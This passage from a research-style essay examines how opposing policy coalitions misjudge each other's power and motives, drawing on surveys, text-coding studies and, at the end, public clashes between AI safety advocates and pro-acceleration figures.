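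We would expect this fall if cooperation corrects people's picture of each other, and Fischer and colleagues attribute it partly to the new style of policy-making. But the number can also fall without anyone changing their mind, because the people involved in a dispute change over twenty years. Suppose 60 of 100 participants show a devil shift in 1984. By the last survey, half of the participants have left, including 30 of the 60. Only 10 of the 50 newcomers show a devil shift, since they missed the worst of the fight. The total has dropped from 60 to 40, although everyone who stayed still thinks what they did before. It would drop further if the angriest people left first.

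The plan also changed what was in dispute. A landowner who knows what she is allowed to build has less to fear from environmentalists than one whose permit depends on the next lawsuit. Perhaps clear rules from a court or legislature would have calmed people just as much without cooperation.

Weible and Sabatier's results count somewhat against this explanation. They found that the rival coalitions' beliefs about water quality converged only partly, so the two sides still had plenty to disagree about. The results also make it harder to say how cooperation would have reduced the devil shift. They found that participants were no more likely to rely on science-based beliefs in the collaborative period than in the adversarial one, although cooperation might be expected to make people argue more from evidence and less from values.

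Only one survey was done before 1987, so nobody can tell whether the devil shift had already started to decline. People who were tiring of the fight may have become less suspicious first and negotiated the plan as a result. The conflict was also exceptionally bitter when Sabatier and his co-authors first studied it, and such conflicts often cool down whatever anyone does.

The coalitions' actual influence may also have changed between surveys. Suppose a developer rated the environmentalists' influence at 8 out of 10 in 1984, when it was really 6. The plan then gave them a larger say, and their influence rose to 8. If he still answered 8 in 1990, he would no longer show a devil shift on the power dimension, even though his rating had not changed.

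McDavitt's *The Lake Tahoe Collaborative Partnership* describes another event between the second survey and the last, a meeting in the summer of 1997 where national, state and local politicians discussed the lake's future with interest groups and residents. By then the lake was visibly in trouble. Scientists from the University of California, Davis, measured its clarity at 102 feet in 1968 and 64 feet in 1997, according to the Sacramento Bee's *Is era of cooperation over at Lake Tahoe?* (2011). A shared, visible problem might make opponents seem more reasonable, whether or not they have a plan.

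The cooperation also came under strain. The Bee's editorial warned that the challenges to cooperation between California and Nevada were greater than ever. The planning news service CP&DR reported that opponents of a later regional plan sued the planning agency. Critics, including the Sierra Club, feared that denser building would send more polluted runoff into the lake. Another survey at that point could have shown whether the old suspicions returned with the lawsuits.

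### Swedish wildlife committees

Sweden set up its regional wildlife committees in 2009 to make predator policy more legitimate. Each of the 21 committees has 14 to 16 members, who represent political parties and interests such as hunting, farming, forestry and conservation, and the county governor chairs the meetings. Nilsson and colleagues surveyed all the ordinary members, about 305 people, in 2013 and again in 2017, with response rates of 62% and 71%. The researchers considered the committees a promising setting for cooperation because Sweden has a long tradition of consulting interest groups and the committees have formal authority to make decisions.

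The survey asked members of the two coalitions which interests had the most power over Swedish predator policy, and many named more than one. The table shows how often members of each coalition named conservation and hunting.

| Area and year | Hunting coalition naming conservation | Conservation coalition naming conservation | Hunting coalition naming hunting | Conservation coalition naming hunting |
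|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, 2013 | 85.7% | 0% | 38.1% | 88.9% |
| North, 2017 | 76.2% | 16.7% | 28.6% | 100% |
| Centre, 2013 | 74.1% | 38.5% | 25.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre, 2017 | 51.5% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 77.8% |
| South, 2013 | 73.5% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 100% |
| South, 2017 | 68.4% | 21.4% | 18.4% | 92.9% |

In every row, each side named the other far more often than itself. Nilsson and colleagues found no significant change over the four years in how any of the six coalitions saw its opponents' power. The disagreement between the sides didn't shrink consistently either. In the north, the gap between the coalitions over conservation's power fell from 86 to 60 percentage points, but the gap over hunting's power rose from 51 to 71. Of the six gaps in the three areas, three widened and three narrowed.

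These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped that sitting on a committee together would be enough. However, the coalitions were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The northern conservation coalition had nine members in 2013 and six in 2017, and the southern one had eight in 2013. Nilsson and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the same people's answers at two times and takes account only of those who changed. If *b* people stop naming their opponents and *c* people start, the test statistic is

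(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*),

and it has to exceed 3.84 for the change to be significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose that 27 hunters answer both surveys, nine of them stop naming conservation and three start. The statistic is 36 ÷ 12 = 3, so the test finds no significant change, even though the share naming conservation has dropped by 22 percentage points.

The hunters may have changed in this way. The share of the hunting coalition that named conservation fell in all three areas, and overall it fell from 63 of 82 people (77%) to 59 of 92 (64%). Chance or new members could explain a fall of this size, so it is weak evidence that the committees helped, but it is also a reason not to conclude that they had no effect. The corresponding share of the conservation coalition barely changed, from 27 of 30 people (90%) to 33 of 38 (87%).

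The surveys also began only in 2013, when the committees had existed for about four years, so any improvement in the first few meetings would have come too early to show up. Every region had a committee, so the researchers couldn't compare regions with and without one. If relations between hunters and conservationists were getting worse across Sweden, the committees might have prevented a decline, and the figures would look just as flat.

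Coalition members did change their minds about the power of government agencies. In 2013, only two of the 112 people in the two coalitions named agencies among the most powerful influences. In 2017, 95 of 130 did. Nilsson and colleagues connect this to Sweden's centralised predator policy, but the policy was already centralised in 2013, so they don't fully explain such a sudden jump. The new answers were probably more accurate, because the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency makes the final decisions on how many predators each region should have. Yet most people who named the agencies still named their opponents too.

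As with the northern figures from 2013, the differences between the coalitions don't show which side was wrong. Both may have had good reasons for their answers. The hunting coalition outnumbered the conservation coalition on the committees by 82 to 30 in the first survey and 92 to 38 in the second, so a conservationist at a regional meeting would naturally have felt surrounded. A hunter might have been thinking of national rules that no regional committee could change. As a rough check, Nilsson and his co-authors could have used the answers of people who belonged to neither coalition, of whom there were about 75 in 2013, going by the response rate.

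The survey measured only perceived power. If the meetings convinced hunters that conservationists were honest people with a reasonable case, the survey would not have detected it. This is a serious gap because a few years of conversation seem more likely to change people's views of an opponent's character than their views of her influence in Stockholm.

### Shared beliefs or shared identity?

Nilsson and colleagues also tried to find out what a forum would need to change. The advocacy coalition framework starts from shared beliefs, whereas social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel developed in the 1970s, starts from people's sense of belonging to a group. People boost their self-esteem by seeing their own group as better than others, and come to think that the other group's members are all alike. A forum should concentrate on the policy dispute if beliefs cause the devil shift, but if identity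 causes it, members might get further by building a sense that they belong together.

The researchers defined each coalition in two ways. Both definitions included the official representatives of hunting or conservation. One added people who said they shared the interest's views and worked with it, while the other added people who identified with it and worked with it. They then used a chi-square test to see which definition produced the larger difference between the two sides.

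Grouping people by belief produced the larger chi-square value in seven of twelve comparisons, and grouping them by identity did so in the other five. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that the devil shift is more pronounced between coalitions of belief and call this finding robust. The result looks closer to a tie, since a fair coin would land heads at least seven times in twelve tosses about 39% of the time. A larger chi-square value also need not mean a larger misperception, because the value depends on group size and would double if twice as many people gave the same percentages of answers. The two definitions also overlapped, with a correlation of 0.77. Hunters mostly agree with other hunters and identify with them, so it is hard to separate the two causes by asking hunters about both.

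### Trust in watershed partnerships

In California and Washington State, people with competing interests in a river and the land that drains into it often meet in watershed partnerships, which try to reach decisions by consensus. Leach and Sabatier studied why some participants trust each other more than others do. Trust was higher where people did not think their opponents had more power than their allies.

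Correcting beliefs about power may well make people more trusting, since someone who expects to lose any vote has reason to be careful about revealing what she would settle for. But mistrust could also come before the mistaken beliefs about power. A farmer who suspects the environmentalists of lying to him may start to suspect that they have friends in the state government too.

Alternatively, the way a partnership runs its meetings could affect both. If the chair lets the environmentalists set every agenda, the farmers will think, correctly, that their opponents have more power and that the process is unfair. Leach and Sabatier's other results make this a serious possibility. They found that trust depended more on whether people thought the negotiations were fair and legitimate than on whether the partnership had a record of reaching agreements. Trust was also higher in partnerships with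 clear rules for making decisions and small, stable groups.

Questioning the same negotiators every year could help show whether overrating opponents' power lowers trust or low trust leads people to overrate it. If people who overrated their opponents one year trusted them less the next than others who had started out equally trusting, that would suggest that the beliefs about power came first. An experiment would be better still. It could, for example, randomly assign half of a set of new partnerships to start with a neutral chair and written voting rules, and let the other half run their meetings as they liked.

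More trust isn't always a sign of better judgment, either. A negotiator can trust an opponent who is misleading her.

Leach and Sabatier also found that negotiators who belonged to more voluntary associations were no more trusting, and in some analyses less so. This is some evidence that not every kind of social contact builds trust. Psychologists have found much the same in research on prejudice between groups. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies and found that people with more contact with other groups were less prejudiced, but the correlation was only −0.22, so contact accounted for about 5% of the variation. The correlation was somewhat stronger, at −0.29, where the organisers had deliberately created good conditions for contact.

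The effects of a good meeting can also fade once people go home. In one study, Israelis and Palestinians who attended a camp together had better attitudes to the other side by the end. Nine months after they returned home, much of the improvement had faded, although their attitudes were still more positive than before the camp. People in a policy forum also go back after every meeting, often to organisations that pay them to oppose the other participants.

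### When a forum might help

Researchers have proposed several conditions under which a forum might bring opponents closer, but have tested almost none of them for their effect on the devil shift.

The condition with the most theory behind it is a "hurting stalemate", in which everyone finds the present situation unacceptable and nobody can change it alone. Each side then has a reason to negotiate and knows that the other does too. Consistent with this, Leach and Sabatier found that political stalemate was associated with more trust. But Koebele (2016), in *Using the Advocacy Coalition Framework to Understand Collaborative Policy Processes*, noted that most empirical work on the framework had overlooked the idea. A test would need to compare forums that began in a stalemate with forums that an official created without one. The Swedish committees are closer to the second kind, since the government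 set them up to make its policy more legitimate.

During a stalemate, the two dimensions of the devil shift may even have opposite effects, with overrating opponents' power making people more willing to compromise and overrating their malice making them less willing. Suppose that winning a fight over a dam is worth 100 to a campaigner, losing is worth nothing, and fighting takes 10 off either result. Her opponents offer a compromise worth 45. If she correctly believes she has a 60% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, so she rejects the offer. If she overrates her opponents and puts her chance at 40%, fighting is worth only 30, and she accepts. But if she also thinks there is a 50% chance that they would break the agreement and leave her with nothing, the offer is worth only 22.5 to her, and she fights. In a case like this, correcting only her view of their honesty could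 make a compromise possible, while a compromise would become less likely if only her view of their power were corrected.

Whether people can take the dispute elsewhere also seems to matter. Fischer and colleagues report that Leach and Sabatier found less trust where participants had other places to pursue their goals. Participants may find it hard to trust a negotiator who could go to court, or people who already distrust a negotiation may be more likely to look for a court. *Collaboration in a polarized context*, by Swette, Huntsinger and Lambin, describes one case in which some people involved in planning for a public forest in the American West formed an alternative group. This made the original collaboration less effective and eventually derailed the whole process. The study was about collaboration more generally, not misperceptions of opponents.

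Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith proposed in 1993 that opponents are more likely to debate productively in a forum that is prestigious enough to make all the coalitions attend and where professional norms dominate. They meant that participants should share scientific standards for judging evidence. Nilsson and colleagues believe the Swedish committees had enough prestige, but they had no information about the norms. The Swedish results therefore suggest that prestige isn't enough by itself, but they don't show whether professional norms help.

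Authority might matter because people have little reason to reconsider their opponents in a meeting that decides nothing. The Swedish committees deal with hunting arrangements and compensation and approve regional plans, but those plans have to follow national ones. Earlier research found that members had less influence than they had expected when they joined. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that this limited influence may be why the devil shift persisted, though they also mention that members may have had too little time or that the meetings may not have built trust. They acknowledge that these explanations are guesses, because every committee had the same powers and they couldn't compare weak committees with strong ones.

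A long-running arrangement in Washington State suggests that giving participants authority doesn't guarantee good relations. Quinn, Mendoza and colleagues (2026) describe the agreements negotiated in 1987 and 1999 on logging in private forests, which better protected streams and fish while keeping the timber industry viable. They say no other state has anything comparable. The agreements led to binding rules and a programme for improving those rules as new research came in, so the participants had real influence and a scientific task. Even so, some participants have complained of deep-seated conflict and said the programme has lost its original spirit of mutual respect. In 2021 the state auditor found that the programme wasn't meeting its goals.

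Forum designers also have to decide whom to admit. Leach (2006), in *Collaborative public management and democracy*, examined a random sample of 76 watershed partnerships in California and Washington and found that some excluded people. A forum that admits only moderates may look successful because its members had little devil shift to begin with. Admitting the most hostile people makes meetings slower and more expensive. Koebele also warns that negotiators who disagree strongly may need long deliberation before they trust each other, or may settle for the weakest proposal that nobody objects to.

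Forum organisers could also borrow from the experiments that corrected people's beliefs about their opponents. Before the first meeting, they could ask each side to state its own positions and guess the other's, then show everyone the results. This would take an afternoon. Repeating it with the same people a few years later would show whether the forum had improved their guesses.

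## How groups portray opponents in public texts

Public texts are easier to get than survey responses, which depend on busy people agreeing to answer questions. Researchers also rarely have surveys from both before and after a crisis, whereas groups publish newsletters, press releases and social media posts for years, so researchers can see how they described their opponents at almost any point. Most research on these texts uses the narrative policy framework, which treats the devil shift as a pattern in what people write rather than a belief.

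### From a belief to a score

Shanahan, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *The Narrative Policy Framework*, describe a policy story as having a setting, characters, a plot and a moral, which is usually the policy that the narrator wants. The characters are villains who do harm, victims who suffer it, and heroes who promise to put it right. Coders read each text and count them. If *H* is the number of times a group presents its own side as a hero, and *V* the number of times it presents its opponents as villains, the group's score is

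(*H* − *V*) ÷ (*H* + *V*).

The score runs from −1, for a text with only villains, to 1, for a text with only heroes. Researchers call a negative score a devil shift and a positive one an angel shift. Suppose a newsletter opposing a new dam presents the campaigners as heroes three times and the builders as villains nine times. Its score is (3 − 9) ÷ 12 = −0.5.

Researchers have differed on which heroes to count. Smith-Walter, Fritz and O’Doherty (2022) explain in *Sanctuary Cities, Focusing Events, and the Solidarity Shift* that the 2013 article that introduced the score misprinted the formula, so that only the narrator seemed to count as a hero. Some later studies followed the misprint, and others counted every hero in the text. This choice can change the result. If the dam newsletter also praises a judge six times, counting every hero gives (9 − 9) ÷ 18 = 0, which no longer indicates a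 devil shift.

Smith-Walter and his co-authors counted all the heroes and villains in 164 documents about sanctuary cities, the American cities and counties that limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. The documents dated from 2010 to 2017, and 64 supported sanctuary policies while 66 opposed them.

| Average per document | Supporters of sanctuary policies | Opponents of sanctuary policies |
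|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 2.38 | 1.83 |
| Villains | 2.56 | 5.14 |
| Victims | 4.63 | 2.44 |
| Score | −0.08 | −0.50 |

The opponents' score, which looks like a strong devil shift, partly measures how they portrayed groups outside the rival coalition. In their texts from before 2017, 84% cast undocumented immigrants as villains and 77% did the same with criminals, but neither group is the coalition that lobbies for sanctuary policies. Someone who writes about crime will mention criminals, and her score will be negative even if she never mentions the people who disagree with her about policy. Sanctuary jurisdictions, which do belong to the other side, appeared as villains in 93% of the texts, so some of the score does reflect how the writers portrayed their opponents, though the total doesn't show how much.

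Counting characters can also miss what a text emphasises. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025), which adapts the scheme for computer analysis, points out that two articles can both cast climate activists as heroes and the government as a villain, but one can mainly attack the government while the other mainly praises the activists.

### Strong devils and weak ones

A more basic problem is that the score does not measure how powerful a text makes an opponent seem. A text that calls an opponent corrupt and unstoppable gets the same score as one that calls him corrupt and powerless, although only the first could exaggerate his power.

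Merry studied e-mails and press releases from two gun-control and two gun-rights organisations. She assessed whether each text portrayed a character as good or evil separately from whether it portrayed the character as strong or weak. Besides the familiar devils and angels, she found what she calls the "devil diminished", a wicked opponent who is losing strength, and the "angel in distress", a virtuous group that needs help. A group that writes mostly about diminished devils plays up its opponents' malice but plays down their power.

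The groups did use the devil shift, but they used the angel shift, glorifying their own side, more often. Their choice varied with the coalition and the purpose of the message. According to Smith-Walter and colleagues, Merry found that fundraising messages leaned towards the angel shift and calls for political action towards the devil shift. This is a little surprising, since people usually assume that groups demonise their opponents to raise money. Perhaps donors want to hear that the group can win, while people asked to contact a legislator need to feel that the other side is about to win.

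It is less clear which side of the gun debate vilifies more. An earlier study by Smith-Walter and others found a larger devil shift in texts from the National Rifle Association (NRA), which defends gun rights, than in texts from the Brady Campaign, which wants stricter laws. But when Merry analysed about 10,000 of the two groups' tweets, the Brady Campaign used more villains, and both scores were close to zero, at 0.15 for Brady and −0.04 for the NRA. In her later study of e-mails and press releases, the gun-control side used both the devil shift and the angel shift more than the gun-rights side did. A group's score in one medium therefore doesn't reliably predict its score in another, and it is even weaker evidence of what the group's staff think.

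### Winning, losing and the New York ban

Researchers expected losing coalitions to use the devil shift in their texts and winning coalitions to use the angel shift, much as Sabatier and his co-authors expected losers to think worse of their opponents. In a dispute over wind turbines off Cape Cod, the winning coalition did move from a devil shift to an angel shift over time. A Swiss debate about schools also fitted the expectation. But two studies in Colorado found no link between winning or losing and the shift a coalition used, and Shanahan and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent.

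Pattison, Cipolli and Marichal (2022), in *The devil we know and the angel that did not fly*, studied Twitter messages about fracking in New York from 2008 to 2018, a period that includes several years before and after the state banned it. They used software to classify the sentiment of messages, and coded those of influential users on both sides by hand. Before the ban, the pro-fracking coalition portrayed the governor as a devil.

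After the state banned fracking, the share of messages with devil language fell. The winners, who had opposed fracking, used less of it but didn't use more angel language, which praises one's own side. The losers used less angel language and didn't use more devil language. Both sides seem to have calmed down, or at least to have lost interest in portraying heroes and villains.

In the survey of the same conflict, by contrast, Katz found that losing was associated with misjudging influence. Both findings can be right. A gas executive may still think that environmentalists run the state but see no point in tweeting about it when there is no decision left to influence. The people who tweeted after the ban may also have been different from those who tweeted before it. Using software adds another difficulty, because a message that says fracking poisons wells is negative without necessarily accusing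 anybody. Twitter users are at least freer than press officers in what they write. Pattison told Colgate University's *Professors Andrew Pattison and William Cipolli III explore how people talk politics* that the site is more anonymous than Facebook, where people try to stay civil with friends and relatives.

The sanctuary debate offers a partial parallel. In January 2017, opponents of sanctuary jurisdictions won a victory when President Trump signed an order against them. The opponents' texts then contained an average of 2.9 villains, down from 5.5, but they also contained fewer characters overall, and the score didn't change significantly. Because the score is a ratio, it can stay the same even when the number of villains falls by half. Only ten of the opponents' texts date from after the order, so even the drop in villains is uncertain.

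The opponents made heavy use of the 2015 fatal shooting of Kathryn Steinle in San Francisco, after which police arrested an undocumented immigrant. Smith-Walter and his co-authors expected more of a devil shift in the opponents' texts after the shooting, but they found no significant change in the score or in the average number of heroes, villains or victims. The opponents were already blaming people at a high rate, and the shooting gave them a new story in which to do so. Their choice of heroes did change. Trump appeared as a hero in none of their texts before the shooting and in 23% of those after it, while state officials almost stopped appearing as heroes.

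### Emotions ascribed to allies and opponents

Fullerton and colleagues looked for hostility in the emotions and beliefs that people ascribed to others in the debate over Arkansas's ban on gender-affirming care for minors, which includes treatments such as puberty blockers and hormones. They separated these statements from those in which people described their own feelings and beliefs. This method is closer to the original idea of the devil shift than counting villains is, because it captures claims about opponents' states of mind.

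The coalitions tended to ascribe negative emotions to opponents, but they mentioned negative and positive emotions about equally often when describing allies. They probably mentioned allies' negative emotions to win sympathy and opponents' to criticize them. For example, a parent who says that her child is frightened wants sympathy for the child, but if she says that a legislator is frightened of her child, she is accusing him of prejudice. The total number of negative emotions is therefore a rough measure of hostility.

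The study also identified two strategies, "Unifying" and "Acknowledging", that people can use towards opponents as well as allies. The devil-angel score omits both. For example, it would not count an activist's statement that her opponents sincerely want to protect children, because the statement casts them as neither villains nor heroes.

Researchers could use this method to look for actual errors by comparing the emotions one side ascribes to the other with those the other side expresses. Some of the material already exists. In *Examining emotional belief expressions of advocacy coalitions in Arkansas' gender identity politics*, Fullerton and Weible analysed what witnesses told legislators about the ban and found that negative emotions were among the best indicators of which coalition a witness belonged to. If supporters of the ban called its opponents angry when those opponents had mostly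 expressed fear, the supporters would have misread or at least misdescribed them. Witnesses can hide anger from a committee, however, so this comparison would still have the usual weakness of the self-description benchmark.

### Vilification as a tactic

The main objection to all these studies is that groups choose their words for effect. Shanahan and her co-authors don't dispute this, and they say the framework isn't meant for judging whether a story is true.

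A group may vilify its opponents to widen a conflict. If it is losing among the people already involved, it can try to win support from others by telling them that a powerful few are profiting at everyone's expense. In the Cape Cod dispute, the losing coalition described costs as widely spread and benefits as concentrated among a few 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the winning coalition. *Shaping the Scope of Conflict in Scotland's Fracking Debate* (Stephan, 2020) reports that both coalitions in that debate also tried to influence how wide the conflict became.

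Another reason is that anger attracts attention. In *Emotions and Policy Views*, Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025) examined citizens' social media posts and political parties' messages from 2013 to 2024 and found a sharp rise in negative emotions, above all anger. Content that provoked anger attracted significantly more engagement. A press officer who tracks engagement will learn to write angrier messages even if she is no angrier herself.

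Anger can bring in money too. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rage giving* describes windfalls for charities on both sides of American political divides, and reports that donations to groups like the NRA can surge when gun-control measures are in the news. This seems to conflict with Merry's finding that fundraising messages lean towards the angel shift. But the news may already have made people angry, so the group only has to convince them that it will spend their money well.

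Political e-mail is especially poor evidence of sincere belief. For *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2025), Mathur, Wang and colleagues collected more than 100,000 e-mails from over 2,800 campaigns and organisations in the 2020 American election cycle. Most of the e-mails used at least one of six manipulative tactics, such as a sensational subject line, to get people to open them, and the median sender used such tactics 43% of the time. These tactics need not involve opponents, but a sender who will mislead supporters to get an e-mail opened may also mislead them about opponents.

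Even if a group believes what it writes about an opponent, the portrayal may be accurate. Studies of wording can't show that a group exaggerated, because they don't compare its texts with what the opponent actually did. For example, a newsletter that calls a chemical company a villain ten times and calls nobody a hero scores −1, the strongest devil-shift score, whether or not the company poisoned a river.

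Researchers can check a text against facts, as Merry did for gun violence itself in *Warped Narratives*. She examined about 67,000 texts from 15 gun groups and concluded that both sides distort the issue by concentrating on unusual people and places. Gun-control groups, for example, emphasise white victims, children and mass shootings in suburbs. A Rutgers University review of the book, also titled *Warped Narratives*, notes that mass shootings and defensive gun use are far less common than suicides and violence between people in cities. Death records provide a benchmark for claims like these. Researchers could similarly check what groups write about an opponent's spending or voting record, which would test at least part of the power dimension.

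### Whether members come to believe it

Defenders of this research can reply that vilification matters even when the groups publishing it don't believe it, because their readers might. Members hear about the other side mostly from their own organisation. If it tells them regularly for years that their opponents are ruthless and well funded, many will presumably come to believe it, and some will later join the staff.

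Several experiments support part of this. Shanahan and her co-authors report that people who read a story that fits their existing beliefs hold those beliefs more strongly afterwards. Members of an advocacy group mostly read stories of this kind. In an experiment on restoring bison to public lands, stories were more persuasive when a villain caused harm on purpose than when a system caused it. But a similar experiment on campaign finance found more support for reform when no one intended the harm. In experiments on climate change, Jones found that the hero contributed most to a story's persuasiveness, so villains may be less useful than campaigners think. People who liked the hero were more willing to accept the story's assumptions and its solution.

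Algan and colleagues showed Americans videos designed to induce positive or negative emotions. Negative emotions increased support for trade protection and restrictive immigration policy. An angry message can therefore change people's policy views through the mood it creates, apart from any argument it contains.

All of these experiments measured opinions about policy, but the reply depends on stories changing beliefs about opponents' power or motives. The closest evidence comes from the experiments that corrected such beliefs. If a few sentences telling partisans that the other party rarely supports violence could still have an effect a month later, years of messages saying the opposite could plausibly have one too. This is only an analogy, though, since people may resist good news about their opponents more than bad news, or may stop reading alarming e-mails after receiving many of them.

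For *The Role of Threat in the Emotional Discourse of Gender Policy Conflicts*, Crawford, Fullerton and Weible interviewed advocates on both sides of American disputes over abortion and gender-affirming care. The advocates described feeling threatened by their opponents, and some feared physical violence. They were talking to researchers rather than donors, so the alarm in this debate is probably more than a fundraising device. But the interviews can't show where the fear came from. An advocate may have learned it from her organisation's newsletter, or she may have received a threatening letter that the newsletter then reported.

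An organisation could test fairly cheaply whether casting opponents as villains distorts its members' views of them. It could randomly send half of its new members its usual messages and the other half messages with the same policy arguments but no villains. After six months, researchers would ask both groups how much influence the other side has and what it wants, and compare the answers with the best available benchmarks. If the first group's answers were further off, the villains in the messages would have caused a devil shift in Sabatier's sense. It would be difficult to find an organisation willing to take part, because the results might show that its own messages mislead members.

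### Polarization entrepreneurs

Most of this research assumes that people vilify their opponents to win the dispute. *Polarization Entrepreneurs* (Stefes, Gabehart and Olofsson, 2026) describes people who use the dispute to solidify their ideological base, extend their influence into other policy areas or gain an advantage in elections. Unlike the policy entrepreneurs long studied by scholars, who promote a solution and wait for a moment when politicians might adopt it, these polarization entrepreneurs don't aim to resolve the dispute.

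A settlement can be a loss for a politician who has built her following on attacking an opponent. Suppose she campaigns against a proposed wind farm, and the developer offers to move the turbines out of sight. The residents may be delighted, but she loses her best issue, so she has reason to call the offer a trick whether or not it is one. An opponent who seems both malicious and strong is the most useful to her, because supporters might forgive a well-meaning opponent and ignore a weak one.

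This limits how much accurate information can help. The corrections that worked in experiments changed the minds of people who sincerely believed something false. A polarization entrepreneur may already know the truth, and a forum that brings her closer to her opponents threatens her position. Her supporters may be sincerely mistaken, but they will hear her version much more often than a researcher's correction.

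Stefes and colleagues base their account on existing theories and Donald Trump's political rise, and they propose a research agenda. They don't estimate how many such people there are. The label would also be easy to misuse. Saying that opponents only want to keep the fight going is itself an accusation of bad motives, and an activist who refuses a compromise may just think it is a bad one.

How people behave after they win is better evidence of whether they wanted the policy or the conflict than what they say during the dispute. Someone who wanted the policy should have less reason to attack opponents once it passes, while someone who needs the conflict has to revive it or find another. Opponents of fracking in New York mostly seem to have wanted the ban, since they used less devil-shift language after they got it. A few of them could still have moved on to another enemy without this showing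 in the coalition's average, and finding them would require following individual accounts from one dispute to another.

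## How the two sides of the AI conflict see each other

Nobody seems to have measured a devil shift among people who work on AI policy. The closest research is by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff. *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses a case study and a survey to examine how AI policymaking in the United States became polarised after looking bipartisan at first. But polarisation alone doesn't show that either side misjudges the other's power or motives.

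For now, the only evidence is public statements about opponents and various records to compare them with. The records can show whether a particular charge is true, but not how many people believe the false charges or whether each side tends to err in the direction the theory predicts.

### Two coalitions with untidy edges

The safety coalition wants to slow the development of advanced AI or place binding limits on it, mainly to prevent severe harm. The pro-acceleration coalition wants faster development and few binding limits. Transformer (2026), a publication on AI politics, similarly sorts super PACs into "pro-safety" and "pro-innovation". Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

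Members of the safety coalition disagree about how much to ask for. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* describes people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, who want to halt or slow AI development until researchers can understand and control the technology. Encode, a three-person organisation, worked on a much milder California law. Anthropic, the coalition's richest member, builds some of the most powerful models in the world, so members who want to stop companies from building such models agree with it on some issues and oppose it on others.

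The other coalition includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* treats AI development as a moral duty, and Leading the Future, a super PAC network he helps fund. The American right is not united behind them. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside Conservative Coalitions Battling AI Policy* (2026), several conservative groups are competing to shape AI policy, and Steve Bannon called the struggle one of the most intense facing the Trump administration. OpenAI's position has also changed. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

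Many critics of the industry belong to neither coalition. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, argues that talk of existential risk has often drawn attention away from harms that companies already cause. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use technical safety tools to steer regulators away from legal requirements and towards voluntary standards. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big AI", although people at the two companies have funded opposite sides of the same elections.

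These critics sometimes fight alongside the safety coalition, as they did in 2025 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, described a broad new alliance in *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, but added that its members would find it harder to agree on what they wanted than on what they opposed.

### Fear-mongers and profiteers

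In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

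Regulatory capture means that a company or industry gets regulators to serve its interests, for example through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks's post shows both dimensions of the devil shift. He accuses Anthropic of frightening people for profit, and he attributes a wave of legislation across the country to that one company.

Anthropic disputed both the accusation and how far apart the two sides were. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes Clark calling the attack "perplexing", since he thought the company and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

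Leading the Future describes its opponents in more general terms. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the group's mission to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, "and those who support that agenda". On this view, the safety coalition may mean well, but it helps China.

During its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, the Midas Project and several other small groups that had criticised its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI suspected that rich competitors might be behind the groups, and Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, told reporters that the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Encode's Nathan Calvin, who thought OpenAI had trouble believing that people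 could "actually care about this".

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project gave a similar account. He wrote that if OpenAI had asked only whether Musk was funding him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead the company wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports that Encode accused OpenAI of intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to support Musk in the lawsuit and hadn't been fully open. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also argued that delivering a subpoena through a sheriff's office is standard procedure.

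A subpoena is somewhat better evidence of sincere suspicion than a post on X, because it costs money and invites bad publicity. But a company trying to frighten its critics would also send one, so this evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI misjudged the groups or was simply fighting them.

The safety coalition accuses its opponents of recklessness and, more harshly, of greed and capturing government. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accuse AI companies of gambling with everyone's life, though a person can do that out of optimism rather than malice. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO for its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Critics of large technology companies use similar language. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's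 AI Super PACs* (2026) summarises the companies' agenda as "Buy the Politicians. Control the Future of AI."

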